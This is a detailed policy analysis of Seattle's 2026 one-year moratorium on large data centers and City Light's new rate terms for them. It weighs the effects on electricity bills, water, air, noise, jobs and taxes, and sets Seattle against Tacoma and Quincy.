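Without a special rate, the data center would join Seattle City Light's "high demand" class, which covers businesses with a maximum demand of 10,000 kilowatts (kW) or more, according to the utility's *Current Rates*. The table below compares the 2026 prices in the City of Seattle's *An Ordinance relating to the City Light Department* with the 2027 prices in City Light's April draft of the new rate ordinance.

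| Charge | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Residential energy, per kWh | 13.38¢ | 14.17¢ |
| Residential base charge, per month | $12.00 | $16.78 |
| High demand, peak energy, per kWh | 11.12¢ | 12.04¢ |
| High demand, off-peak energy, per kWh | 5.56¢ | 6.02¢ |
| High demand, per kW of the month's highest peak-period demand | $5.18 | $5.70 |
| High demand base charge, per day | $178.05 | $347.13 |

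Peak prices apply about 56 percent of the year, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. Monday through Saturday except on major holidays. At the 2027 prices, the 50 MW data center would pay about $36.5 million a year, or $104 per MWh. A separate rate class would also charge it the missing $30 per MWh, raising its price to $134 per MWh and its yearly bill to about $47 million. Other customers' rates would not change.

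Whether a $30 gap is realistic depends on the price of new power and how much of the $104 is left to buy it after wires, taxes and other costs. If those other costs were $40 (an assumption), $64 would remain, and a $30 gap would mean that new power costs $94 per MWh. City Light's credits for large customers who send it surplus solar power are a rough benchmark for that price. They range from $31 per MWh in May to $94 in September and average $60 over the year. At $60, the data center would more than cover the cost of its power, and other customers would gain slightly.

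But a data center needs power even on a December night in a dry year, delivered over lines that may not exist yet. That power is worth more than surplus solar, so the true cost is probably well above $60. Even so, a data center on City Light's ordinary rates would not necessarily burden other customers, because those rates are already fairly high for a large customer.

### Have data centers raised rates elsewhere?

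The evidence does not support Sutton's claim, in his TikTok video, that household rates had soared wherever these companies had built. Ryan Hledik of the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, presented research on electricity prices to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, in spring 2026. Axios' *Seattle-area electricity rates are set to soar* reports his finding that, after inflation, prices in Washington and Oregon rose faster than national prices between 2019 and 2024. Washington's prices were still lower in 2024, at 10.13 cents per kWh compared with 12.94 nationally.

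Research that Hledik co-authored found no single cause of higher costs. Axios' summary does not include data centers among the main suspected causes, which are aging transmission and distribution systems, extreme weather and wildfires, volatile natural gas prices and state energy policies.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, whichever side uses it. The price comparison stops in 2024, so it misses most of the recent boom in AI data centers. State averages can also hide a sharp increase at one small utility. In a state with many data centers, prices might have risen for unrelated reasons, or might have risen even faster without the extra electricity sales.

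Tacoma Public Utilities, a city-owned utility about 30 miles south of Seattle, made a much more alarming estimate. In 2023 it projected that serving one new 50 MW customer at its existing rate for large newcomers would require a 9.4 percent rate increase in the first year to make up the lost revenue. The utility was arguing for a new rate, and no such customer had arrived. But the arithmetic is plausible because Tacoma's power was very cheap. Under its 2023 prices, the data center in the example above would have paid about $59 per MWh, compared with about $83 under City Light's prices that year.

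The difference also explains why Tacoma's 9.4 percent figure does not apply to Seattle. Tacoma's smaller utility had a larger loss to spread over fewer sales. In the Seattle example, the same 50 MW raises a household's bill by less than 1 percent.

These findings are compatible. Data centers may have had little effect on average statewide prices up to 2024, but a single one whose rate is too low to cover the cost of serving it could still raise its neighbors' bills.

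### What the July policy requires

Seattle addressed who would pay for the power in Council Bill 121231, which set City Light's rates for 2027 and 2028. The council committee that oversees the utility had the bill on its agenda on 1 and 15 July, according to Seattle Channel's *Parks and City Light Committee* (2026). The full council passed the rates unanimously on 21 July, according to KIRO 7's *Council approves 9.5% Seattle City Light rate hikes* (2026). The new rates start in January 2027, but the terms for large data centers took effect immediately.

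The large-load policy covers data centers that request 10 MVA or more of new or expanded service. All five of the April projects were far larger. Seattle City Light describes four main terms:

- **Price.** The data center pays the incremental cost of its electricity, meaning the added cost of buying and delivering the power it needs. City Light says this will be higher than other customers' rates.
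- **Service agreement.** The company signs a contract that makes it financially responsible for the infrastructure and related costs for the life of the agreement.
- **Queue.** City Light provides service only once the necessary power supply and infrastructure are in place.
- **Curtailment.** The company must invest in conservation and in ways of reducing its use when demand peaks.

According to City Light's April slides, the company pays for new infrastructure upfront, while the utility finds the power and transmission. This is the best protection against stranded costs, since City Light already has the money if the company leaves. The long-term power supply is harder to protect. If City Light signs a 20-year contract for wind power and the data center closes in year eight, the company still owes the remaining costs under its agreement, but a bankrupt company may not pay them. City Light's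 public descriptions of the policy do not mention a deposit or guarantee for that case.

They also don't give a price per kilowatt-hour. City Light has described a method for setting the price, which makes sense because the cost of new power will depend on when a data center applies and where it wants to build. But the method leaves a lot to the utility's judgment. A developer can't look up the rate as a household can, and has to wait for City Light to work out what the extra supply costs.

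The policy is also narrower than Seattle City Light first suggested. The utility's draft strategic plan proposed new rate classes for "certain new large commercial and industrial customer uses", but the July terms apply only to data centers. A new 50 MW factory would still seem to qualify for the ordinary high-demand rate, even though City Light would have to find as much new power for it as for a 50 MW data center.

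When Review Panel members asked in April whether households were subsidizing large customers, staff said they did not believe so. They also said "it's not fair and it's not right" to let new large customers benefit from decades of investment in hydropower. Staff said the only deliberate subsidy in the rates is the discount for low-income customers.

### Tacoma's earlier version

Tacoma's utility board approved its own rate class for very large customers in October 2023, with a planned start on 1 January 2024. Tacoma Public Utilities had received many inquiries from prospective customers wanting more than 10 average megawatts, and it had little spare power when demand was high. The board's proposal was more detailed than City Light's public account of its policy, so it better shows how such a rate can work.

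A very large customer in Tacoma pays the incremental cost of energy and capacity, plus a service fee of up to 10 percent, and the ordinary charges for local delivery. It also pays for its substation and any other infrastructure it needs, and has to accept curtailment. If the power supplier's contract ends, Tacoma can find a replacement and change the customer's price to match.

Several provisions cover customers whose demand differs from what their contracts specify. Each month the customer pays for at least 60 percent of the highest demand in its contract over the previous 11 months, even if it uses less. A customer that exceeds its contracted demand pays three times the normal demand charge on the excess. An existing customer that grows by 10 average megawatts within a year has to negotiate a new contract. In the meantime it pays Bonneville's rate for new resources, which doubles after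 12 months unless Tacoma grants an extension.

Both cities set their threshold at 10, but Tacoma measures average use in megawatts, while Seattle measures the capacity of the connection in megavolt-amperes (MVA). A data center with a 10 MVA connection, a power factor of 0.95 and an average load of 80 percent would use 7.6 average megawatts, so it would fall under Seattle's policy but not Tacoma's. Tacoma's class covers any kind of large customer, including a factory that Seattle's policy would leave out.

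Tacoma also requires its utility board and city council to approve each contract, which gives the public a chance to see the terms. This would have answered one of the Seattle campaign's main complaints, which was about nondisclosure agreements. Tacoma Power's *Schedule NLL* (2025), the rate for new large customers below 10 average megawatts, shows that the new boundary was in use by April 2025.

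### The 9.5 percent increases

Other customers' rates are going up too. The July ordinance raises City Light's rates by an average of 9.5 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, which compounds to almost 20 percent. City Light projects further increases of 7 to 11 percent a year through 2032. If that happens, rates in 2032 will be between 57 and 82 percent higher than in 2026.

The five April projects did not cause the first two increases. They were still inquiries, years from opening, and would have used little or no power by the end of 2028. Seattle City Light gave its own reasons the day after the vote:

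- **Inflation.** Prices for electric parts and materials rose nearly 39 percent from 2020 to 2025. Transformers went up 23 percent, and wire and cable 93 percent.
- **Old equipment.** The utility has to replace underground cables and transformers, overhaul the generators at its dams and update its technology.
- **Growing demand.** It needs new wind, solar, batteries, transmission lines and plants that can run on demand.

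Seattle City Light also listed the commitments it made to get a new license for the Skagit dams.

Data centers are part of the third reason, although both of these posts mention only electric vehicles and the switch away from fossil-fuel heating. In its strategic plan, City Light names data centers and electric transportation as the main causes of the 13 percent growth it expects by 2035. Customers are therefore already paying to prepare for some data center growth, but the plan does not give a dollar amount.

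A typical household will pay about $10 more a month in 2027 and another $10 in 2028. People who paid the 4 percent drought surcharge until the end of March 2026 will see 2027 rates about 5 percent higher than what they paid then. Small households face the largest percentage increases because the monthly base charge is rising from $12.00 to $16.78 and then to $23.55. The bill for an apartment without electric heat will rise 16 percent in 2027, from $39 to $46.

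Some existing data centers face smaller increases than that. The high-demand class gets an average increase of 9.1 percent in 2027, and City Light's example of a data center on the downtown network gets 5.7 percent. In May, a Review Panel member asked why the largest customers were getting a smaller increase than households. According to Seattle City Light, staff answered that small changes in when those customers use electricity had slightly reduced the cost of supplying them. Downtown customers' costs have also grown more slowly, and they still pay more per kilowatt-hour than similar businesses elsewhere in the city. These explanations are reasonable, but a renter facing a 16 percent increase might not find them satisfying.

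A less visible change to the drought surcharge favors households. The surcharge used to be a percentage of the whole bill, but the new rules apply it only to energy charges, so customers who use the most energy pay more of it. For the high-demand data center in City Light's examples, a 2 percent surcharge would rise from $19,676 to $27,335 a month.

Customers of nearby utilities also face large increases. Puget Sound Energy, the private utility that serves much of the surrounding region, has asked for increases that would add about $51 a month to a typical household's electric bill by 2029, according to Axios. In July 2026 Tacoma Public Utilities was considering average increases of 6.6 or 7.8 percent. Juarez pointed out at the July vote that Seattle would still have some of the lowest electricity rates of any major American city.

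### Would the right rates have been enough?

If large data centers have to cover their own costs, it is less clear why Seattle also needed to ban them for a year. The Seattle Times' opinion piece in August made roughly this argument, and Steve Rubstello made a version of it to the council in May.

The critics are mostly right about bills. The large-load policy deals directly with cross-subsidies and stranded costs, and it has no one-year limit. It also applies throughout City Light's territory, including Tukwila, where Seattle's moratorium does not apply. The moratorium took effect about six weeks before the policy, but no data center could have been built and connected in that time.

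The policy's weak point is the phrase "incremental cost". City Light already has to add wind, solar and battery capacity for the growth it expects. If it also needs power for a data center, someone has to decide which new contracts are for the data center and which are for everyone else. Assigning the cheapest new wind farm to the data center would leave other customers with more expensive ones, even if the data center paid its contract in full. Large buyers can also raise the price of new power for everyone by competing for the same projects and transmission lines. A rate that covers only the data center's own contract would not cover that increase.

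Money also can't immediately solve a shortage of engineers or equipment. In 2024 the median wait for a new service connection was 54 weeks. By June 2026 Seattle City Light had reduced it to between 36 and 46 weeks, depending on the type of project, and was aiming for 26 by the end of the year. Developers of housing and other ordinary buildings also wait for these connections, and several large data centers could make the wait longer even if they paid for all the staff time they needed.

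The queue helps with the power shortage by making data centers wait until City Light has found enough power. That could be difficult, since City Light estimates that it will need more than 3,500 MW of new power by 2045, according to the news service The Center Square. High prices may not discourage many data center companies, which the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission describes as relatively insensitive to price. They might pay the higher rate and join the queue.

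A utility may be unable to refuse data centers. In 2023, Tacoma considered refusing to serve very large customers, but its staff warned that this might violate the utility's obligation to serve everyone in its territory. If City Light has a similar obligation, it can charge data centers more and make them wait, but it may not be able to refuse them service. A city can refuse to permit the building, at least temporarily, and this is the main thing the moratorium adds.

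The moratorium is less useful for saving engineers' time, because it applies to building and land-use applications, and companies can ask City Light about power before they apply for either. In June, after the moratorium took effect, the utility was still discussing the proposed rates with companies that had inquired about data centers. City Light would also have to study any project in Tukwila.

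When the Seattle City Council voted for the pause, it expected to consider a separate rate for large new customers that same month, according to the moratorium ordinance's findings (Seattle City Council, 2026). Since the new rates would provide most of the protection for electricity bills, the case for also stopping construction rests mainly on limited staff and supply, and on effects that an electricity price does not cover, such as noise, water use and the loss of industrial land.

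## Water, air, noise, jobs and taxes

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of day and night. The cooling method determines how much water the building uses and affects how much noise it makes, and electricity rates don't address either.

### Cooling water

Evaporative cooling uses the most water. Water evaporates in a cooling tower, and the vapor carries the heat away. Removing each kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 liters, which the operator has to replace with fresh water. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water past the servers. If fans and chillers pass the heat to the outside air, the building needs almost no new water for cooling but usually uses more electricity. Some closed loops still pass their heat to an evaporative tower, so the label "closed-loop" alone doesn't show how much water a building uses.

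*Inside One of 18 Data Centers Operating in Tukwila Industrial Park* (South Seattle Emerald, 2026) describes a reporter's tour of a DataBank site with closed-loop cooling. DataBank said the site had used the same cooling water since opening in 2000. The site uses about 50,000 gallons a year, all for sinks, toilets and similar uses, which DataBank said was half what an average family of four uses. Burkhard Englert, chair of computer science at Seattle University, thought this was consistent with a well-built closed loop. But he called the company's framing "legitimately informative but self-interested" because other data centers use far more.

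Amazon's water figures fall between the extremes. Its data centers worldwide withdrew about 2.5 billion gallons in 2025, or 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour, according to *Amazon discloses 2.5 billion gallons used by data centers*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. Amazon says it uses outside air for about 90 percent of its cooling and evaporates water only in the hottest hours. The total excludes the water that power plants use to generate the data centers' electricity.

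The table applies these rates to the five projects proposed in April, assuming they all run at full power all year. It uses DataBank's comparison, which implies that a family of four uses 100,000 gallons a year.

| Cooling method | Water per year, all five projects | Equivalent household use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation all year | 1.3 billion gallons | about 51,000 people |
| Amazon's 2025 average | 102 million gallons | about 4,100 people |
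| Closed loop, at DataBank's 50,000 gallons per site | 250,000 gallons | about 10 people |

The mayor's 1 May statement said that a single data center can consume as much water as a city of 50,000 people. Based on the first row, it would take all five Seattle projects, evaporating water all year, to use that much. The largest, at 120 MW, would use about as much as 17,000 people do at home. The claim may be true of a very large campus elsewhere, but it is a poor guide to what developers proposed in Seattle.

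Seattle's mild climate also makes year-round evaporative cooling unlikely. The Centeris data center in Puyallup, about 30 miles south, cools with air and uses water only above a certain temperature, according to a state working group's *Tax Revenue & Economic Development Subgroup Findings* (Washington State Department of Revenue, 2025). But a data center like this uses its water on the hottest days, when gardens also need it and the region's rivers are running low, so its demand can be large in August even if its annual total is small.

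Dry cooling would suit Seattle because its extra electricity use would be greatest in summer, while City Light expects its worst shortages in winter. The city could require dry cooling and add little strain on the power supply in winter.

Drought came up often in the campaign. Evan Sutton of Troublemakers told FOX 13 Seattle that the entire state was in a drought emergency for the fourth year in a row. Some of the earlier emergencies may have covered only part of Washington. The April 2026 declaration covered the whole state, but that does not show that Seattle's own reservoirs were low. Water supply is still a long-term concern for the city. Seattle Public Utilities' *Climate Action Roadmap* (2025) lists managing supply under changing conditions as the utility's first measure for adapting to climate change.

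The council gave Seattle Public Utilities until 30 October 2026 to analyze data centers' water use and propose rates that would protect other customers. It also told the utility, in the moratorium ordinance, to consider non-potable water for cooling (City of Seattle, 2026). The utility had apparently not published the analysis by early December, so it may have missed the deadline or sent the council something that neither has released. Seattle therefore still seems to lack a public estimate of how much water a large data center would need and what it should pay. State lawmakers are discussing higher water standards and mandatory reporting of water use, according to *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026).

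### Tracing the mayor's asthma figure

The mayor's office wrote in its statement that by 2030, air pollution from data centers could cause "an additional 600,000 asthma cases annually in the US" and 1,300 premature deaths. It credited these figures to Brennan and Finn's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2025), published by the AI Now Institute. The institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* describes the toolkit as "primarily geared toward stopping, slowing, and restricting" data center development.

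The numbers originally come from *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper estimated how much pollution data centers cause through their backup generators and the power plants that supply them. It then used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to estimate where the pollution would spread and how many people it would harm. It projected about 600,000 asthma *symptom* cases and 1,300 deaths in 2028.

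The word "symptom" was dropped somewhere between the study and the mayor's statement, which changes what the figure means. A symptom case is a bout of symptoms, such as coughing or needing an inhaler, and one person with asthma can have many in a year. "Asthma cases" suggests 600,000 people newly developing the disease. Business Report's *Former EPA officials warn of health risks from US data center surge* is among the accounts that kept the word.

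The mayor's year, 2030, is also out of date, but the mistake is understandable. Early coverage of the study gave that year, including Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Boom Risks Health of Already Vulnerable Communities* and Musto's *Air pollution caused by AI tech could lead to 1,300 U.S. deaths*. The current version uses 2028.

The mayor's statement also left out that these figures assume rapid growth in data centers. The study's central estimates of annual deaths are much lower if growth is slow:

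| Year and scenario | Data centers' electricity use | Deaths from backup generators | Deaths from power plants | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 million MWh | 32 | 401 | 433 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 million MWh | 54 | 650 | 705 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 million MWh | 97 | 1,165 | 1,262 |

All of these deaths, including those for 2023, are modeled estimates. The estimate for the high-growth case ranges from 947 to 1,576. The model's projections of power plant emissions are based on regulations as of May 2018, so they may now be too high or too low. Han and colleagues call the national impact modest. In the high-growth case, data centers would account for about 3.5 percent of the health costs of burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings.

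The national numbers fit Seattle badly because power plants account for 92 percent of the deaths in the table's high-growth case, and City Light gets most of its electricity from dams. At the study's national average, the five April projects running at full power would cause about seven deaths a year. Of these, backup generators would cause about one every two years. Han and colleagues warn against using their results to support or oppose particular projects, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale. Seven is probably much too high for Seattle, but the true figure depends on where the extra electricity comes from.

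### Dry-year power and diesel generators

Dams emit no smoke, but a data center that runs on hydropower can still raise emissions elsewhere. City Light's dams are already in use, and in a dry year some of the extra power the utility would buy for a large data center would probably come from plants that burn natural gas. Even in a wet year, electricity that goes to a data center can't be sold to neighboring utilities, which may burn more gas instead.

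If gas plants supplied a tenth of the five projects' maximum annual electricity use, they would add roughly 130,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, assuming about 0.4 metric tons per megawatt-hour. That is about what 28,000 typical cars emit in a year. Any harmful air pollution from the plants would affect people downwind, who may live far from Seattle.

State law should limit the extra emissions. Washington requires its electricity supply to be carbon-neutral by 2030 and entirely renewable or zero-carbon by 2045, and its cap-and-invest law sets a declining limit on emissions, including those from imported electricity. City Light's July policy also makes a new data center wait for its power supply. If that supply is new wind and solar, the extra emissions could be small. But the working group warned that any large new use of electricity makes the state's goals harder to reach, because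 the grid is already short of capacity. It also found that data center operators and renewable energy developers had built or bought many times more clean energy worldwide than Washington's utilities had, so the companies could help meet those goals if the city required them to.

The mayor's statement describes carbon emissions as worsening air quality, which confuses two kinds of pollution. Carbon dioxide warms the climate but does not trigger asthma. Fine particles, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides cause the immediate harm. The same power plant often emits both kinds, though Han and colleagues found that the regions with the least carbon-intensive electricity did not always have the lowest health costs.

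Backup generators matter more to the neighbors because they burn diesel, usually at ground level and close to where people live or work. Operators run them mostly for tests. In Virginia, they often run for 10 to 20 hours a year, and in 2023 they emitted about 7 percent of what their permits allowed. At some data centers in Quincy, in eastern Washington, the figure was between 3 and 12 percent. In a long blackout, a data center could reach its annual limit within a few days.

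City Light's rules could make Seattle's generators run more often. The July policy requires large data centers to invest in ways to cut their use of grid power when demand peaks. One cheap way is to switch to diesel, and the EPA allows up to 50 hours a year of non-emergency running under certain conditions. That is two and a half to five times as long as typical testing. City Light's demand peaks on cold winter evenings, when still air can trap pollution near the ground. The city could avoid this by requiring batteries or cleaner generators, or by not counting diesel as a reduction. The council has asked for proposals to limit fossil fuels for backup power, but it passed the electricity terms first.

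### Noise and heat

Generators are loud but rarely run, while fans and chillers run all the time. Cooling with air instead of evaporating water can therefore save water but create more noise.

The only direct local account of the noise comes from South Seattle Emerald's tour of DataBank. It reported that four generators and a water-pumping station in a walled yard were loud enough to make normal conversation difficult. Outside the walls the noise was minimal, and the reporter heard no hum from the street. This was a single visit without a sound meter, but it suggests that walls can contain the noise of a small data center close to homes.

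The three projects that remained after April would each have been 8 to 25 times the size of the average data center in that industrial park. Seventeen of the park's 18 data centers report their capacity, which totals 80 to 113 MW, or about 5 to 7 MW each. Ten identical machines make ten decibels more noise than one, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. A large site would therefore need better walls, quieter fans or more distance from its neighbors, but this is an ordinary engineering problem that a noise limit can address.

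(The park's capacity is hard to square with the estimate that all 30 existing data centers use only about 40 MW, which follows from Kim's comparison in The Seattle Times. The buildings may run far below capacity, or Kim's count may have left many of them out.)

A 120 MW data center at full power releases as much heat as 80,000 space heaters of 1,500 watts each. The council's findings list heat as a risk to nearby residents, but the ordinance doesn't estimate how much a large data center would warm the surrounding streets. In winter, a data center could pipe its heat to nearby buildings, as Councilmember Bob Kettle said one downtown already does. This is one of the few advantages of building in a city, since a rural data center has few buildings nearby to heat.

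### The industrial south

Two of the three projects that remained in May were in SoDo and the third was in Tukwila. Sundberg reported that Rebecca Young told councilmembers that communities in South Seattle and Tukwila had "historically borne the brunt of industrial development and pollution" and should not become "sacrifice zones". The lower Duwamish River, which runs through this area, has been a federal Superfund cleanup site since 2001.

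Young's objection is an environmental justice argument. Regulators usually review one project at a time, and each may look acceptable by itself, but people breathe the combined pollution from every source. The EPA treats fine particles as harmful even below the legal limit, so a new source can do damage in a neighborhood that meets every standard. The same amount of pollution also does more harm where more people already have asthma or heart disease, or can't afford to move or see a doctor.

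Front and Centered, a Washington environmental justice group, matched 81 data centers across the state to Washington's Environmental Health Disparities map, which combines pollution with measures such as poverty and race. Nearly half were in census tracts that score 7 or above out of 10, and over half were in tracts with the highest shares of people of color, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*.

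The health finding is weaker than it sounds, because the map ranks tracts in tenths and scores of 7 to 10 cover 40 percent of them. If data centers were scattered at random, about 32 of the 81 would be in those tracts, and Front and Centered found about 40. Data centers also cluster, and the Tukwila park alone could account for more than a fifth of the sample. The finding about race may be stronger, depending on how many tracts count as having the "highest" shares.

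Young's argument, though, requires only that the neighborhoods around SoDo and Tukwila have more pollution than most and that large data centers would add to it, whether or not there is a statewide pattern. The first claim is well established. The second is true mainly of generator exhaust and noise, because most of the pollution from producing the electricity would occur elsewhere. A strict limit on diesel would therefore address much of the health concern, but not the complaint that the same neighborhoods always get the industrial buildings.

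### How many jobs?

In his May testimony, Neil Patel of the Georgetown Business Association said that data centers "do not actually create jobs" and that every property converted into one stops providing work.

Centeris in Puyallup is a useful test because it is an urban co-location center, like those Equinix and Sabey run. It has 21 full-time employees. Outside firms use another 50 to 100 people to maintain its equipment, and each tenant has 5 to 10 full-time staff. Patel therefore overstated the point by saying there are no jobs, but there are few for a building in which the owner has invested $200 million since 2024.

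In August, a Seattle Times opinion piece against the moratorium cited a much more optimistic figure from a Brookings analysis of 93 counties. Total private employment in those counties rose by 4 to 5 percent after the first large data center arrived. The analysis is based on *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, a 2026 paper by the economists Bahar and Wright.

The main difficulty was that companies chose to build data centers in counties that were already growing faster than others. A simple comparison would have counted growth that was coming anyway as an effect of the data centers. Bahar and Wright therefore used a method called synthetic control. For each county with a data center, they built a weighted average of counties without one, chosen so that its employment had followed the same path beforehand. They treated any later gap in employment between the two as the effect of the data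 center. The estimates can still be wrong if companies pick places that are about to grow for reasons that earlier trends don't show.

The revised version of Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* uses more data and now compares places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. This comparison is better in one respect, because companies found both kinds of places attractive. But there are only 52 canceled projects, and whatever stopped them, such as a lack of electricity, may also have held back other employers.

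| | May 2026 paper | Revised brief |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers studied | about 770 | about 1,500 |
| Total private employment | up 4 to 5 percent | no figure |
| Closest industries | information sector up 22 percent | data processing up 56 percent, telecommunications up 43 percent |
| Wages | up about 3 percent | unchanged |
| Home prices | no clear change | up 2 to 5 percent |
| Jobs gained in a typical county | about 4,400 | about 100 to 200 |

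The percentages for the closest industries grew, but they are percentages of a small base. The 4,400 figure counts all private employment, while the revised estimate appears to cover mainly the closest industries, so the two job totals aren't exactly comparable. Still, Brookings no longer reports the gain that the opinion piece relied on, and its new estimate is much closer to Patel's view.

Other research is mixed. Bahar and Wright cite a 2024 study of Texas by Michael Hicks that found no measurable effect on total employment. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* reports an average gain of 3.5 percent in the host county, with metropolitan areas getting most of the benefit. If that is right, Seattle might gain more than a rural county would.

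There are good reasons to doubt that such percentages apply to Seattle. If 4,400 jobs amounted to a gain of 4 to 5 percent, the typical county in the May paper had around 100,000 private jobs. King County, which includes Seattle and Tukwila, has well over a million, and no data center will add 4 percent to that. Bahar and Wright excluded counties that already had large data centers before 2008. They also found that co-location centers did less for local employment than the campuses that Amazon, Google and Microsoft build for themselves. All three companies City Light named in April build or run space for others.

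Industry estimates are much higher because they include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. A report by the consultancy PwC for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, put Washington's total at 47,960 jobs in 2023, including 8,990 in the industry itself. That is about 5.3 jobs in total for each direct one. Bahar and Wright's May paper, whose results they later revised, implied a total of about 2.3 for a typical county with a hyperscale center.

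Construction work is the strongest part of the jobs case for data centers. A 21-month project at the Puyallup data center took about 275,000 hours of electricians' work, or roughly 130 full-time years. The working group reported that 2,000 electricians in Washington were unemployed in 2025 and that construction was shifting from the west of the state to the east. A pause in Seattle is a loss for these workers, though they could also build housing or substations if someone funds those projects.

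### Quincy and the price of city land

Data centers reportedly pay about 75 percent of the property tax in Quincy, a town of about 8,500 people in Grant County, according to *What the Data Center Boom Means for Washington Local Governments* by MRSC, a nonprofit that advises cities and counties. Companies began building data centers there after 2006, attracted by cheap hydropower from the Columbia River. By 2025 the data centers had directly created about 900 jobs in the town.

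The ten largest taxpayers in Grant County paid $4.2 million in 2006 and $54.3 million in 2025. The working group called this an increase of 1,277 percent, and the opinion piece repeated "nearly 1,300%", but the new figure is about 12.8 times the old one, so the increase is closer to 1,180 percent. Seven of the ten are now data centers, six of them in Quincy. Quincy has used the tax money for a city hall, a fire station and a water reuse system, and residents approved a bond for a new high school.

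Other property owners benefited too. Washington limits how quickly a city can raise its total property tax, with an allowance for new construction. When a data center adds a lot of taxable value, the city spreads its tax over a larger base and the rate falls. Quincy's rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of property value in 2006 to $0.88 in 2025. For a $400,000 house, that cut the city's tax from $1,248 to $351 a year.

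This overstates the gain somewhat. The city's rate is only one part of a property tax bill, which also includes schools and the county. Rates also fall when house prices rise, with or without data centers. Quincy's success also had drawbacks that tax figures don't show. Data centers use 37 percent of Grant County's energy, local hydropower can no longer meet demand, and residents told Inside Climate News that they were losing land to new transmission lines.

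Seattle could not repeat this because its tax base is much larger. The two SoDo projects had a combined maximum of 129 to 195 MW. At $20 million per megawatt, they would be worth $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion. Seattle's taxable property is worth roughly $300 billion, so the projects would add about 1 percent to it and lower the tax rate by about as much. Servers lose value quickly, so the added value would shrink unless the owners kept replacing them. A state tax break on equipment would also reduce the city's sales tax revenue.

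The larger difference is in what else the land could be used for. Near Quincy, a data center may replace a potato field that employed a handful of people. In SoDo, it would probably take a site that a warehouse, factory or repair yard could use. The net effect on jobs is the number the data center provides minus the number the site would otherwise have provided, which a county-wide average doesn't measure. Building a data center on a site that would otherwise employ 200 people might well mean a net loss of jobs.

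A data center displaces no one if it moves into an empty building, as Centeris did when it moved into a semiconductor factory that nobody had ever occupied. The council's work plan mentions reusing underused commercial buildings and polluted industrial sites as a possible public benefit of data centers. Such sites would suit small co-location centers better than a 120 MW project, which needs a lot of space and a very large power connection.

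Tukwila has more to gain from a data center than Seattle because it is much smaller, so the same building would add a larger share to its tax base. Tukwila would collect the property tax on any data center within its limits, while City Light customers in Seattle and several other cities would share the risk that the building's power would cost more to supply than its owner paid.

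## What the moratorium forbids and allows

The moratorium, Ordinance 127447, stops most applications for large data centers for a year so that Seattle can write rules for them. In April 2026 the city's land-use code didn't define the term "data center". A city can use its land-use code to limit noise, require cleaner generators or keep data centers off industrial land.

### From the announcement to the signature

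On 30 April, Juarez, Lin and Hollingsworth announced a bill for the moratorium and a resolution calling for studies of data centers. The Seattle City Council's announcement described a 365-day ban but gave no size limit. Lin said he wanted regulations that would prohibit "mega data centers" unless they could be sustainable and benefit everyone.

The council introduced the moratorium bill, Council Bill 121214, on 19 May, and the land use committee discussed it the next day. On 3 June the committee approved an amended version 5 to 0, according to the Seattle City Council record. The full council passed it 9 to 0 on 9 June, and it took effect when Wilson signed it on 11 June.

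The most important amendment, from Lin, lets data centers that were already operating expand by up to 20 MVA. The exemption is in the ordinance, so it has the force of law, although Krieg described it in *Seattle Bans Construction Of New Large Scale Data Centers* as a change to the resolution. The council also revised the work plan attached to the ordinance.

In the findings at the start of the ordinance, the council kept the statement that data centers contribute to economic growth by giving businesses processing and storage capacity. Campaigners disliked this statement, and two speakers objected to it on 20 May. One argued that the newer data centers exist to run large language models, not to store anyone's files.

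### From 10 megawatts to 20 megavolt-amperes

On 1 May the Seattle Mayor's Office said the planned moratorium would cover new or expanded data centers of 10 MW or more. By 20 May the bill set the limit in megavolt-amperes, apparently at the 20 MVA in the final law. The higher limit therefore seems to come from drafting in early May rather than a committee amendment, though a staff member said on 20 May that the size was still under discussion.

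At that meeting, Rinck asked how the city had arrived at its definition. According to City Council Transcripts, Lin answered that it came largely from a 20 MW definition proposed in the last state legislative session. (He probably meant House Bill 2515, a data center bill that died in the state Senate.) Lin wanted Seattle, other cities and the state to use the same definition because it would be hard to work together if each had its own. He also said the permanent rules would probably define data centers differently.

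Lin also justified the limit to KIRO 7 by saying that 20 MVA is more than most existing data centers use to support companies, first responders and medical systems. That explains why the law has a size limit, but not why the limit is 20 MVA instead of 10. If Kim's comparison in The Seattle Times is right, the existing data centers average little more than 1 MW, so nearly all of them would fit under either limit. The wish to match the state proposal better explains the choice of 20.

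Lin's only explanation for the change of unit was that it followed from the city's research. Because 20 MVA is about 19 MW, Seattle's limit is slightly stricter than the state proposal it came from.

The change from 10 to 20 matters more. A new 15 MVA data center, which would draw about 14 MW, would have been illegal under the mayor's version but is legal under the council's. It would be about ten times the size of an average existing one, if that average is right. City Light's large-load policy, which starts at 10 MVA, would still apply to it, so the city defines a large data center differently for electricity prices and building permits.

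### What counts as a data center

The City of Seattle ordinance defines a data center as a facility that meets all three of these conditions:

1. Its primary use is housing, operating or co-locating computer and network equipment and handling digital data.
2. It has a capacity of more than 20 MVA.
3. It generally requires uninterruptible power supplies and related equipment, such as cooling, backup power and batteries.

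Almost any building full of servers would meet the first and third conditions, so whether it counts as a data center usually depends on the second. A server building with a capacity of exactly 20 MVA is not a data center under this definition.

The ordinance prohibits the "filing, acceptance, processing, or approval" of applications to establish a data center, expand one, or convert an existing building into one. The ban applies in every zone of the city.

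The ban also applies whether the data center is the main use of a site or an "accessory" use, meaning one that supports something else. A company probably could not avoid the ban by putting a 30 MVA server hall inside a new office complex and calling the whole project offices. The first condition leaves a little doubt, because most of the complex would not be for computing, but the ban covers a data center that is only a "component of a project", so the city would have good grounds to consider the server hall separately.

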